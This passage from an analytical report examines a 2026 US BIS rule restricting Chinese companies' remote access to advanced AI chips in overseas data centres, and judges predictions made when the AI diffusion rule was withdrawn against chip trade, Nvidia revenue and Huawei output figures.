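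Below the threshold, a Chinese developer can run a finished model for many users or train a small one, but it cannot train a leading model from scratch in a useful amount of time. BIS says it wants to stop both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better at stopping the training.

All the large rentals reported in 2025 and 2026 are far above the threshold. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta are at about seven times that level, Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia about 30 times, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia about 108 times.

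TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. As the rule is written, renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend takes the data centre over the threshold, but renting 700 for three years does not. It also matters whose rentals count together. BIS refers in the preamble to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country, and Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have 14.2 million TPP. A careful operator would add them up, because the word "aggregate" suggests that they count together.

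### Linked data centres, changes of use and small amounts of US content

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to *linked data centres*, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of three linked sites, the 7.9 million TPP at each site add up to 23.7 million, almost twice the limit. Many cloud providers routinely link their sites to keep services running when one fails, and the firm suggests they consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

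The customer could do the splitting itself by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. This would work badly for training, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between buildings are much slower than those within one. It would suit a chatbot, since each question can go to a different site. BIS will have to answer questions such as whether data centres count as linked when the customer, rather than their owners, connects them.

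The control also covers chips already installed. If a data centre buys 2,000 H200s for local banks and later leases them to a developer from Hangzhou, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. The Singapore tenant in the earlier example, which leased 2,000 H200s in Malaysia for its Chinese parent, would put the data centre at 31.6 million TPP, well over the threshold. The tenant could no longer avoid the control by arguing that it is a Singapore company, because the location of its ultimate parent is enough for the control to apply.

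The *de minimis* provisions also do not apply. They usually exempt a foreign-made product from the EAR if US parts make up only a small share of its value, but controlled US-origin chips stay under the new control even after they become part of a larger foreign system.

Licence applications get case-by-case review, which produces an odd result. BIS presumes it will refuse if a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary asks to buy B200s, but not if a Malaysian provider asks to buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. The computing power is the same in both cases, though renting has the advantage that the provider can cut off the subsidiary and BIS can cut off the provider.

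The control applies only to "overseas data centers", and a chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, reexported or transferred abroad. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor could therefore still try to rent from a data centre in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would let Commerce regulate such rentals.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a user sees next. It said these do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system, and Alibaba, which runs online shops, have an obvious interest in the exemption.

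Both companies also develop language models, and the same chips can do either job. A provider can see that ByteDance has rented 5,000 chips but usually cannot see which program runs on them, so it will have to rely on a promise in the contract and whatever technical checks the customer accepts. The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to tell apart, since a shop can use a large language model to recommend products. BIS would have good grounds to refuse the exception if such a model could also do general work, but an operator that bought its chips for a recommender may not learn that its customer has switched to one of these models.

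### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold before the rule came out need a licence to continue. They must obtain it within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. Microsoft and G42 each waited more than 90 days for approval in the UAE.

The penalty for missing the deadline is unusual. BIS wrote that these data centres must obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it would refuse them new chips or put them on the Entity List, but it did not write that continuing the service would violate the EAR. A licence authorises an export, a reexport or a transfer, and a data centre that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips makes none of these, at least on BIS's view of renting since 2009. BIS can make the threat anyway, because it can restrict exports to a company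 without first proving a violation. Operators that need new chips every two or three years will probably take the threat seriously, but those content to run their existing servers until they wear out have less to lose.

For goods already on their way when the rule took effect, BIS allowed a separate period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

### The five countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips afterwards. BIS said it chose these countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

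Public evidence explains the choice of the four South-East Asian countries. The largest known rentals to Chinese companies are in Malaysia and Indonesia, and prosecutors describe smuggling routes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The reason for choosing Brazil is less clear from public evidence, since the best-known prosecutions involve other routes.

The licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the reports are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there needs one for the same servers. BIS can more easily supervise companies based in the United States, but the exclusion also gives American cloud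 companies an advantage over local ones that is unrelated to the local companies' own records.

However, it does not free American companies from the control on data centres. For example, a deal by Microsoft to rent 1,000 of those H100s to Tencent would require a licence.

For a local buyer, the new requirement is in one respect stricter than the diffusion rule, which would have let a Malaysian company receive about 1,700 H100s a year through an exception for small orders. BIS mentions no such exception in its summary of the new rule. For large buyers, the main difference is greater uncertainty. The diffusion rule set a ceiling for each country and presumed approval below it, while the new rule has no published ceiling and no quantity that a buyer can count on.

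BIS also warned governments that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, or measures against the companies involved. The import restrictions stand out because BIS controls exports. A country such as Thailand, which sells a great deal to the United States, could be hurt more by restrictions on its own goods than by a shortage of AI chips.

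### Fewer options for chip factories

The remaining change is to the foundry due diligence rule, under which a foundry must presume that a processor made with modern technology is an advanced AI chip. Previously, a foundry could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer, if the foundry verified the chip itself, or if an approved packaging company attested that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

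BIS closed the last two routes to designers that are located in one of the five countries or in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For them, only approval or authorisation of the designer remains. Smaller designers had relied mostly on the closed routes, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*. According to the report, the purpose is to prevent a Chinese company from setting up a front in South-East Asia, dividing a design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

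The change will also affect honest designers. For example, a Singapore start-up might design a network chip with 10 billion transistors, a third of the limit. Until November, an approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count and the foundry could ship the chip. Now the foundry must treat it as an AI chip and needs a licence to send it to Singapore, unless BIS approves or authorises the start-up first.

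Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung Electronics, and their attestations are now less useful to customers in the affected countries. The Korean report also predicts harm to Samsung's foundry business. The extent of the harm depends on how many of these companies' customers are small designers in the affected countries, and no public figure is available.

Senator Warren's complaint that the foundry rule had lost its licence requirement no longer applies to the five countries, but it still holds for a designer in Mexico. The foundry may have to presume that the designer's chip is an AI chip, but it does not need a licence to ship AI chips to Mexico unless it knows that the designer has a Chinese parent company or that the chips are for a restricted use.

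### The earlier buyers under the new rule

The five buyers in the earlier example each ordered 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. The table adds two more orders of the same size to show the effects of the new control on data centres and the exclusion for US companies.

| Buyer | Position from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Polish company, for its own use | No licence |
| Polish cloud provider that will rent all the chips to Alibaba | Licence, case-by-case review |
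| Malaysian company, for its own use | Licence, case-by-case review |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia, for its own use | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Emirati company that is not on BIS's approved list | Licence, presumably as before |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company in China | Licence, case-by-case review since January |

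The Malaysian company's position changed most, because in practice it had not needed a licence at any earlier stage. ABC News reports that BIS will decide such applications case by case, so the company cannot assume approval even if it has no connection with China.

The new rule leaves some doubt about the Emirati company's position. For the most powerful chips, the July arrangement for the UAE relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, which BIS has now deleted. The older license requirement applies to countries in group D:4, and the UAE is no longer in that group. BIS does not mention the UAE in its summary of the new rule. However, BIS is very unlikely to have meant to exempt every company in Dubai four months after drawing up a list of approved ones, so it is safer for a seller to assume that the July arrangement continues.

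The rule ends the argument over whether the licence requirement for sales to the subsidiary had lapsed in May 2025. BIS describes the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers as an existing control and the new requirement as its "logical extension". The subsidiary is now also covered by the requirement for Malaysia, so a seller needs a licence even if the Chinese parent is well hidden.

### Nvidia's scandal and the question of authorship

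Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before, amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Reports differ on what US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing. ABC News describes chips diverted to China, while *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes remote access sold to Chinese companies. Shipping the chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting them out usually was not, so only remote access needed a new rule.

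The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. BIS had been studying remote access since at least August, and lawyers describe the rule as long awaited. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was finalising it, and suggested that the move could help the department answer its critics.

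According to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's staff for foreign and security policy) both ordered and wrote the rule. Agencies often consult each other on export controls, but they do not normally announce that somebody else wrote their regulation. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

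BIS did not explain the sentence. It may simply give credit, or it may be meant to distance the rule from the Commerce Department, whose leaders had spent the year approving chip sales to China and promoting exports. The rule is still legally BIS's own, and companies must take their questions to BIS. Its officials will have to interpret terms, such as "linked data centres", that they say they did not write.

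### Whether earlier rentals were legal

The rule has also started a dispute over whether earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about this in the rule. If the data centres were already unlawful, their suppliers could face penalties for years to come.

The usual view is that they were lawful. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing such access. BIS's conduct supports this view, from its 2009 opinion to the narrow licence requirement in the model-training statement. BIS also describes the new control as "imposing restrictions", which suggests that the restrictions did not already exist.

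BIS could argue from its guidance of 31 May, which describes the headquarters rule as covering chips that are "for" Chinese-owned companies (BIS, 2026). That word can mean more than "sold to". Indosat bought 2,304 chips only after INF Tech had agreed to use them, so the chips were arguably for INF Tech from the start. The argument is strongest where a single Chinese customer takes the whole cluster for most of its useful life, and weakest for an ordinary cloud provider with hundreds of customers. Even in the strong case, a supplier could reply that BIS knew about such arrangements for years and did not object publicly.

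A related doubt concerns the bureau's powers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argued before the rule that existing controls do not clearly reach rented computing power and that Congress should settle the matter by statute. BIS reduced the risk of a legal challenge by tying the licence requirement to shipments and transfers of chips, over which it has clear authority. The requirement looks secure for new shipments, but it is more open to challenge where the chips stay in the same racks and only the customer changes, because BIS must then persuade a court that a transfer has taken place.

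### Reactions and the comment period

Supporters of tighter controls had long wanted such a rule. Representative Moolenaar welcomed it for closing a loophole, and Representative Michael Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, had told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The rule does less than Lawler's bill would, but it took effect while the bill was still waiting in the Senate.

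Lawyers for the industry reacted more warily. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. It advised data centre operators, cloud providers, chip designers and foundries to consider raising their concerns with BIS, and singled out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Companies also have to establish who ultimately owns each large customer, because BIS requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. The rule gives the governments of the five countries little room to bargain. BIS published no conditions for taking a country off the list, whereas the diffusion rule doubled a country's limit in return for security assurances.

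Anyone can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. The sixtieth day after publication is 18 January, a federal holiday, which presumably explains the extra day. Gonzalez (2026) described the controls to corporate compliance officers in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* on 3 December, almost seven weeks before the comment period closes. BIS does not have to answer the comments before the 90-day deadline for existing data centres, which falls 29 days after the period closes. An operator that thinks the threshold is too low may therefore have to apply for a licence, or reduce what it supplies to Chinese customers, before it knows whether BIS will change it.

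## Predictions made in May 2025 and what chip shipments show

The diffusion rule tried to balance controlling a sensitive technology against promoting US exports, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of the repeal. Supporters of the withdrawal expected more exports, and critics expected weaker control.

David Sacks made the broadest claim when he wrote, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go," according to Klimasinska (2025), in *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*. A few days later he told an audience in Riyadh that the rule restricted the spread of American technology around the world. The seven Republican senators thought that if the rule stayed, countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. The ALFA Institute, which had opposed the rule from the start, named Israel and Poland as countries that would look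 elsewhere for chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had warned that the rule could help create a rival set of AI technology led by China. In June, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* suggested that the Huawei chip guidance could discourage foreign buyers and help US chipmakers regain ground.

FDD (2025) predicted on 16 May that China would probably use existing gaps in the controls to reach US technology. Bean wrote in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that one such gap, Chinese companies renting data centres abroad, was unresolved. National Law Review reported that export hawks worried about putting immense computing power in countries such as Malaysia and India.

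| Prediction | Made by | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule, US chips will spread faster among friendly countries | Sacks | Public figures cannot test it |
| With the rule, countries will buy Chinese chips instead | The senators, ALFA Institute, CSIS | Untestable, but output figures contradict the idea that Huawei could soon have replaced Nvidia |
| The Huawei chip guidance will put off foreign buyers | National Law Review | Fits the few known exports, but so does a shortage of chips |
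| China will use existing gaps to reach US chips | FDD, Bean | Supported |
| More large data centres will be built abroad | Export hawks | Announced plans support it; installed capacity is unclear |

BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no period of enforcement to compare with the months after its withdrawal. One can compare the months before and after May 2025, but buyers had been preparing for the rule since January.

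### Malaysia's imports before the withdrawal

The clearest surge in trade came too early for the withdrawal to have caused it. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, up 366 per cent on a year earlier, according to Taiwanese government figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The figure for March 2023 was $3.4 million. Notebookcheck, a technology website, put Malaysia's chip imports at $2.74 billion in April and $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year, 32 per cent more than in the whole of 2024.

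Tom's Hardware linked the purchases to the approaching compliance date. If that is right, the rule changed trade before BIS could enforce it. Early orders would have raised shipments in the spring of 2025 and lowered them in the following months, so comparing those periods would understate the effect of the withdrawal. Comparing all of 2024 with all of 2025 could overstate it by attributing to the withdrawal a surge that the deadline may have caused.

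The Taiwanese figures also include ordinary computers, and neither set of figures shows who used the machines or whether they stayed in Malaysia. Some probably left the country. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A single buyer can also move the regional totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025.

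### Nvidia's sales by region

Nvidia's accounts break down its revenue by region, but the company changed its method in the quarter that ended in October 2025. It had sorted revenue by where it sent the bill, and it now sorts it by where the customer has its headquarters. The table shows the same year under both methods, followed by the next year under the new one. The first column of figures comes from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, except for the total and the remainder under "Other", and the rest come from the company's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

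| Revenue, $ billion | Year to January 2025, by billing location | Year to January 2025, by headquarters | Year to January 2026, by headquarters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| China, with Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | under "Other" | under "Other" |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 |

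Billing addresses reveal little about where Nvidia's customers are based. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in the year to January 2025, but its breakdown of revenue by customer headquarters includes Singapore under "Other", which totaled only $4.4 billion. Companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China therefore accounted for at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billings.

Under the new method, sales to customers based outside those three places fell slightly in the year of the withdrawal, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65 per cent. The fall doesn't contradict Sacks, even though "Other" includes all of Europe, India, Malaysia and the Gulf, because Nvidia sells mainly to server makers. If Humain buys its servers from Supermicro, Nvidia's sale counts as American, and if a Polish company buys from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia's sale counts as Taiwanese. US chips could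 therefore spread quickly through friendly countries without changing the figure for "Other".

Nvidia's revenue from China in the year to January 2025 was $7.9 billion higher when counted by customer headquarters than by billing location, so it must have billed Chinese-headquartered customers for at least that much outside China. Some of that may be the offshore buying that worried critics, but it took place before the withdrawal, and Chinese companies such as Lenovo also build servers for customers elsewhere. Revenue from China fell to $19.7 billion the following year, more because of the H20 restrictions and Beijing's resistance to imports than because of the diffusion rule, which would have left the presumption of denial for China in place.

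### The Gulf and the world total

The UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences both before and after the withdrawal, so growth there tests the bilateral deals rather than the withdrawal. The largest figures are for announced projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts 5 gigawatts of these in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, out of almost 24 gigawatts across those two countries, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It notes that projects of this size are more likely to be delayed or fail in these countries than in the United States or Europe.

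The UAE would probably have attracted data centres under many different export policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled what makes a site profitable and found that how quickly it could get electricity mattered most. A year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the UAE ranked highest among the countries it compared. The war with Iran, however, made investment in the UAE riskier. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

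Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The estimate does not separate chips delivered before May 2025 from those delivered later.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 large systems and put 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, which leaves 10 per cent for the rest of the world. That study covered only a sample of known systems, while the newer estimate of 18 per cent follows chips through customs. The difference in method could explain the whole rise, so the rise is not clear evidence in favour of the withdrawal. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese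 bank MUFG, gives the same 75 and 15 per cent as estimates for 2025–26, crediting Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. These are probably the older data again, so they don't show that the shares stayed the same. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Ownership of chips is easier to track than their location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures count a Microsoft chip in Abu Dhabi as Microsoft's, so they cannot show whether chips spread to other countries. They do suggest that much of any spread came from American companies building abroad rather than local companies buying their own chips.

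Rapid growth in demand makes raw totals hard to interpret. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a country has to buy about 2.5 times as much computing power every year just to keep its share of new chips. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, to $107.6 billion a quarter. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank behind one of the smuggling estimates, found that chip production had become a limit on how fast anyone could build. When factories are at full capacity, removing a limit on exports mostly changes where the chips go. The right test of Sacks's claim would be the share of new chips that went to the diffusion rule's middle group each quarter, but no public source in this debate reports that figure.

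### Huawei's output and exports

The prediction about Chinese substitutes depended on Huawei having chips to sell. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI based the 2026 Huawei figure on the memory available for each model. The total is made up of 750,000 of the 950PR (which uses slower, more plentiful memory), 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C.

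Huawei's chips are also weaker. The two 950 models perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000, and the 910C has a TPP of up to 12,800. Converting the whole output into H100s gives:

(1,070,000 × 8,000 + 430,000 × 12,800) ÷ 15,824 ≈ 890,000

Epoch AI's own figure for Huawei is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Across its uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6 per cent. The conversion probably overstates the usable computing power of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's less mature software makes poorer use of the hardware.

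Other estimates give different numbers of chips but a similar scale. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, which it considered very generous, and calculated that these would provide 5 and 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in those years. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story published by Gulf News, reported a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including stock, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so that would be about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

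Chinese customers wanted more Ascend chips than Huawei could make. Tom's Hardware reports that planned production of the 950PR was expected to fall short of demand and that its price had risen by about 20 per cent. US limits on Nvidia's sales to China and Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 pushed Chinese companies towards Ascend chips, which left fewer for export. If Huawei had exported a tenth of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would have received the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, or 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Israel and Poland could have turned to other suppliers, as the ALFA Institute feared, but few chips would have been available.

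This shortage also makes it hard to credit the Huawei chip guidance with keeping Ascend chips out of other markets. The guidance may have deterred buyers, but Huawei had few chips to sell them.

Huawei's interest in foreign customers grew during 2026. In June its cloud business was only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). By July it was reportedly preparing to launch its first AI chip in South Korea in the last quarter of the year (Chen, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, 2026). It was also exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei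 Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026).

The November launch counts against any claim that Washington had shut Huawei out, since the 950's TPP of 8,000 puts it within the guidance's general terms. But the launch does not prove that Huawei exported any chips, because a cloud service can reach foreign customers from servers in China. Huawei has not published the number of customers. Its plans in South Korea support neither side of the 2025 debate. South Korea was one of the diffusion rule's partner countries, with almost unrestricted access to US chips, so neither the rule nor its withdrawal explains those plans. Demand that Nvidia could not meet is a more likely reason.

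### Chinese customers and data centres abroad

The critics' prediction about existing gaps has held up best. Chinese companies dominate the rental market for computing power from US chips in South-East Asia, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. This fits the deals by ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech, although she gives no count of rented chips. Smuggling estimates exclude this rented computing power. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, and its median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents covers the period up to the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what changed in May.

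Renting was already legal, and the H20 restrictions of April 2025 also encouraged it, so the withdrawal was not the only cause. The best evidence that the withdrawal mattered comes from comparing individual deals with the rule's text. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, for example, is larger than the rule's ordinary limit for the whole country, so the cluster's owner would have needed a special authorisation or a much smaller project. This comparison does not depend on trade statistics or on what buyers did in the spring of 2025, but it covers only a few reported deals, some of which may never go ahead.

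The evidence on data centres in general is less direct. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That total includes about four years of investment from before the withdrawal, and data centre investment pays for land, buildings and power as well as chips.

Better evidence comes from November 2026, when bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The article appeared on 13 November, three days before BIS released its new rule, when lenders knew only that tighter controls were possible. If the prospect of licensing could stop that much lending, its absence during the previous eighteen months probably helped projects get started.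 But the smuggling investigations were also unsettling lenders, and the bankers' estimate does not separate the two effects.
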